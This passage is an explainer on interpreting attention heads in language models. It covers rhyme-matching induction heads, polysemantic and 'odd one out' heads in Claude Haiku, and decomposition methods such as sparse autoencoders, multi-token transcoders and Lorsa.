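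The census probably overstates the variety, because most of its operations describe where the attended token is rather than what it means. A head that always attended from a pronoun to the noun it refers to would seem to perform several operations, since the noun might be 3 tokens back or 80. Luger and colleagues instead used HeadVis to study what content four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 respond to across a broad sample of text, and got a clear answer for only some of the heads.

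### An induction head that matches rhymes

Luger's team found that some induction heads in Haiku's middle layers don't need an exact repeat of the current token. In one poem, one of these heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. Other heads match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or the first items of two lists.

To find out what the head was matching, the team used feature attribution. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, such as "this token is a line break". A separately trained network, here with 10 million features, approximates the vector at each token as a sum of a few features, each multiplied by its strength. An attention score is a product of two such vectors, so researchers can multiply it out like a pair of brackets in school algebra:

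score(i, j) ≈ Σₘ Σₙ a(m) b(n) × (f(m) W_Q) · (f(n) W_K) / √d

Here a(m) is the strength of feature f(m) at the attending token i, and b(n) is the strength of feature f(n) at the attended token j. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The full sum also includes terms for constants and for whatever the features don't capture.

The largest term for "gleam" paired a feature for its vowel sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The invented numbers below show how such a pair could determine where the head attends.

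| Feature at "gleam" | Feature at the line break | Line break after "dream" | Line break after "night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ee" sound at end of line | line break after an "ee" sound | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| "ee" sound at end of line | any line break | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| all other pairs | | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score | | 5.0 | 1.0 |

After softmax, a lead of 4 gives the line break after "dream" about 55 times the weight of the other one.

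Attribution through the OV circuit multiplies each feature at the attended token by W_V and W_O, then measures the result's projection onto each possible output feature. In this case, the main input feature was "this token is a line break" and the main output feature was "the next token is a line break". An ordinary induction head copies in the same way, so this head differs only in its fuzzy matching.

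QK attribution explains a token's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Many models also add positional information when they compare queries and keys, and the features in the residual stream don't contain that information.

Several feature matches can contribute to one attention score. Kamath's team gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". One pair of features linked "Mary" to the token after "Mary". Another pair, largely independent of the first, consisted of two features for the names of aunts and uncles. In a simpler prompt about Aunt Sally, the team removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from the QK circuits of the relevant heads. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and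 predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the feature helps direct attention, although the team had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, partly because later heads compensated.

### Three functions in one head

An early-layer head in Haiku is named for helping to track line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one and, with help from heads that count characters, computes how long the line is. Luger and colleagues found that, on a broad sample of text, it also links the parts of long words that the tokenizer splits, such as "interpret" and "ability". It does the same with years, so in 1776 it attends from "776" to "1".

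Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so three kinds of token pair don't necessarily mean three functions. To check, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three kinds of pair. The team treats such clusters as a clue, not proof, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score. In this case, the clusters match the attention patterns, and the three functions cover most of the examples the team looked at.

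Even the function for years had an unexpected limit. Haiku's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and attribution on individual examples suggested that the head handled them all. But when the team tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The exact cutoff might differ in another prompt. Testing only 1776 and 1945 would not have revealed it.

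### A function nobody can state precisely

Kamath and colleagues also studied heads that help Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. In these heads, a feature for "about to give an answer" at the end of the prompt matches a feature for "correct answer" at one of the options, and the OV circuit copies that option's letter.

Luger's team found no multiple-choice questions in the texts on which one of these heads was most active. The head's attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what it did, and its queries, keys and outputs did not form separate clusters.

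Feature attribution suggested that in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, the head in each case attended to content the model had marked as relevant and copied it when the model was about to mention it. The features were entirely different in each setting, so it remained unclear whether the head had one function or many similar ones.

The team passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that gave a similar result. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in settings other than multiple-choice questions. These features point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. In the same test on the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

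Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head probably has one broad function, but they aren't fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the function precise enough to test. Almost any useful attention could count as attention to "relevant content".

### The odd one out

Another head, in the middle layers, attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, but the examples didn't fit the initial guess that it links related names. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. When "Europe" followed a list of countries, the head attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

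The team then wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all were in a certain country, when one was not. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. Random choice would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

The head scores the foreign city higher because its query and key matrices give a country's own cities unusually low scores. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head applies these matrices, the average falls to −0.47, while the average for a country and foreign cities is close to zero.

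On ordinary text, this rule explains much less. Some of the head's strongest examples contain no places, and others link places in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger's team concludes that it has isolated only part of what the head does, even with places. The 98% therefore measures how reliable the rule is in one kind of sentence, but not how much of the head's normal activity the rule covers.

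#### Why the head attended to "a"

In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The attention pattern alone makes this look like noise. In the QK attribution, the largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambia feature at "a".

An earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", a Zambian charity named earlier in the text, and its OV circuit wrote Zambia features at "a". A later head then compared Ivory Coast with Zambia.

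The team tested this explanation by changing the country. With "Ivory Coast", the attention weight on "a" was 0.87. It fell to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. These results support the rule that a place from the same set gets less attention. But 0.27 is far below 0.87, so something more specific to Ivory Coast must have contributed.

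### Three reasons a head can be hard to describe

A polysemantic head performs several unrelated functions, as the line-width head seems to. In attention superposition, one function is spread over several heads and may not be recognisable in any of them. A function can also be high-rank, meaning it depends on many independent directions. A head with 128 dimensions can compare up to 128 such directions, and if most of them matter, no short list of features will describe the function. The answer-selection head may be an example.

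Unlike an MLP neuron, an attention head can be polysemantic without superposition. An MLP neuron always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation. If it responded to both years and line breaks, later layers would receive the same vector for both and would need other neurons' outputs to distinguish them. Superposition means this sharing of work between neurons. A head can write in many directions. It could add (1, 0) when it links the parts of a year and (0, 1) when it links line breaks, and later layers could distinguish the two without using any other head's output. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether their line-width head works alone in this way.

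#### Which kinds have confirmed examples

The evidence is strongest for polysemantic heads. Kadem and Zheng trace the finding to a 2023 study of a four-layer transformer. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested head 10.2 of GPT-2 small on two unrelated tasks. In one, the model had to repeat a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and in the other, it had to continue a shortened web address. On both tasks, removing head 10.2 harmed predictions more than removing any other head in its layer. Judging by attention patterns, Luger's line-width head is a clearer case, but the team hasn't done the most direct test, which would be to split it into three heads that together reproduce the original.

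Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into thousands of simple pieces, each of which can extend across all the heads in a layer. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any given token. One head in the model looks like an ordinary previous-token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token, and other heads in its layer attend there too. When they removed a single piece of the layer's query matrix, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to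 them.

This is strong evidence that several heads share one computation. It doesn't meet the standard of Luger's team, because each head's attention to recent tokens is easy to see on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve "attention head superposition" for layers that perform more computations than there are heads involved, and they don't claim to have found that here. Their pieces are also an imperfect copy of the model. With only the important pieces active, the copy predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8% to 12% of its training.

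No one has yet fully worked out a high-rank function. The answer-selection head is only a candidate, and Luger's team doesn't know whether superposition is involved there too.

### Replacing heads with better units

Heads may often be the wrong unit of analysis, so three methods instead learn a large set of simpler units for each attention layer, with only a few active at a time. Each unit writes in a single direction, so in principle the methods can separate the functions of a polysemantic head and reunite a function spread over several heads.

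#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features. Kissane and colleagues trained one on each attention layer of GPT-2 small, using the combined outputs of all the heads before the final matrix W_O. Typically, about 20 or fewer features were active at a token. Replacing a layer's output with the reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit, and about 80% of the sampled features were interpretable.

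Each feature has a section for every head, and the length of a section shows how much that head contributes to the feature. Researchers inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which led to an estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. However, the features of Haiku's answer-selection head also look unrelated until one sees how the QK circuit combines them, so some of the 90% may have one broad function.

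The features also led to findings that the team could check without the autoencoder. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that had seemed redundant. Their features suggested that head 5.1 needs a match of at least two tokens, while head 5.5 needs only one. When the researchers shortened matches in real text to one token, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

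Some heads in Wang's circuit pass on where the repeated name first appeared. The features suggested that these heads rely on whether that first appearance came before or after the word "and". To test this, Kissane's team replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name when the altered prompts had new names and extra filler text but the same order around "and", and 43% when the only change was from "and" to "alongside".

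A sparse autoencoder works on information the heads have already gathered, so it can help describe what a layer passes on, but it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

#### Multi-token transcoders

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe a multi-token transcoder, which detects a feature at one token, carries it to later tokens using a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes an output there. The weights in the mixture show which heads carry the feature.

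The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, including one that attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. When the team restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features looked less coherent.

Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition and called their results preliminary. The comparison shows that mixtures of heads describe the layer more economically. But several similar heads doing the same job could also produce that advantage, so the comparison isn't the specific example that Luger's team wants. The method also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain them.

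#### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a method called Lorsa to train replacement heads that compute their own attention patterns. In each layer of Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 original heads with about 6,000 small ones, 64 of which were active at any token. They found narrower versions of known heads, including an induction head just for the word "you" that drew almost equally on two of the original heads.

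In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads work together on arithmetic. For "36 + 62 =", three of them carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

He and colleagues calculated how many of Pythia's original heads are needed to account for 90% of each small head's output. About half of the small heads needed only one, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. These figures suggest that many functions are spread over several heads, but they depend on how well Lorsa's units match the model's actual functions. In one comparison, the replacement left 11.3% of the variation in a layer's output unexplained. Most of the small heads were also inactive.

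#### The limits they share

Because every unit writes in one direction, these methods split a broad function into many narrow ones. Lorsa has separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations and Italian text, although a single match-and-copy rule might describe them all. Luger and colleagues suggest testing whether the methods find sensible units by trying them on a few early heads that HeadVis already makes understandable.

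The QK side is even harder to decompose. Each of Lorsa's small heads writes in one direction but needs queries and keys as large as those of an original head, and in Pythia, groups of 64 share the same QK circuit. When He's team made the queries and keys smaller, accuracy dropped sharply. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* studies the QK side directly and identifies small sets of query and key directions that correspond to categories of meaning. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights of individual heads in GPT-2 small and finds pieces that respond to "John" in a duplicate-token head, but none specific to "Mary".

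Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives GPT-2 extra training that makes its attention sparse. In one example, this reduced the number of heads involved in a step from more than 40 to five. The new model is easier to study, but the original may have done the task differently.

### What counts as a change of function

A claim that a head "changed function" on a strange prompt depends on an accurate description of its normal behaviour, which researchers lack for most heads. The line-width head, for example, would seem to change function between a page of short lines and an essay about the eighteenth century, although it does both jobs on ordinary text. It would also seem to fail on the year 1990, which it may never have handled.

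A head can also follow a fixed order of priority. If one kind of token always scores higher than another, the head attends to the second kind only when the first is missing. A jailbreak or typo that removes the preferred token would then shift the head's attention without changing the order of priority. Luger and colleagues don't know how common such priorities are, because they studied one pair of tokens at a time.

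Some labels fail even when ordinary text changes slightly. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that seem to help a model work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. These heads were much less robust to changes in word position or part of speech in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million. The smaller model's heads may perform a simpler operation that happens to help with ambiguous words.

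Kadem and Zheng point out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts all its functions. Likewise, amplifying a "safety head" amplifies whatever else it does. If a function is spread over several heads, one may contribute less on a new prompt while the others contribute more.

Researchers could get better evidence for a change in a head's behavior by comparing which features produce the attention, and what the head copies, on the unusual prompt and on a broad sample of ordinary text. Luger's test with African countries is a useful example to follow because it changed only the name of the country.
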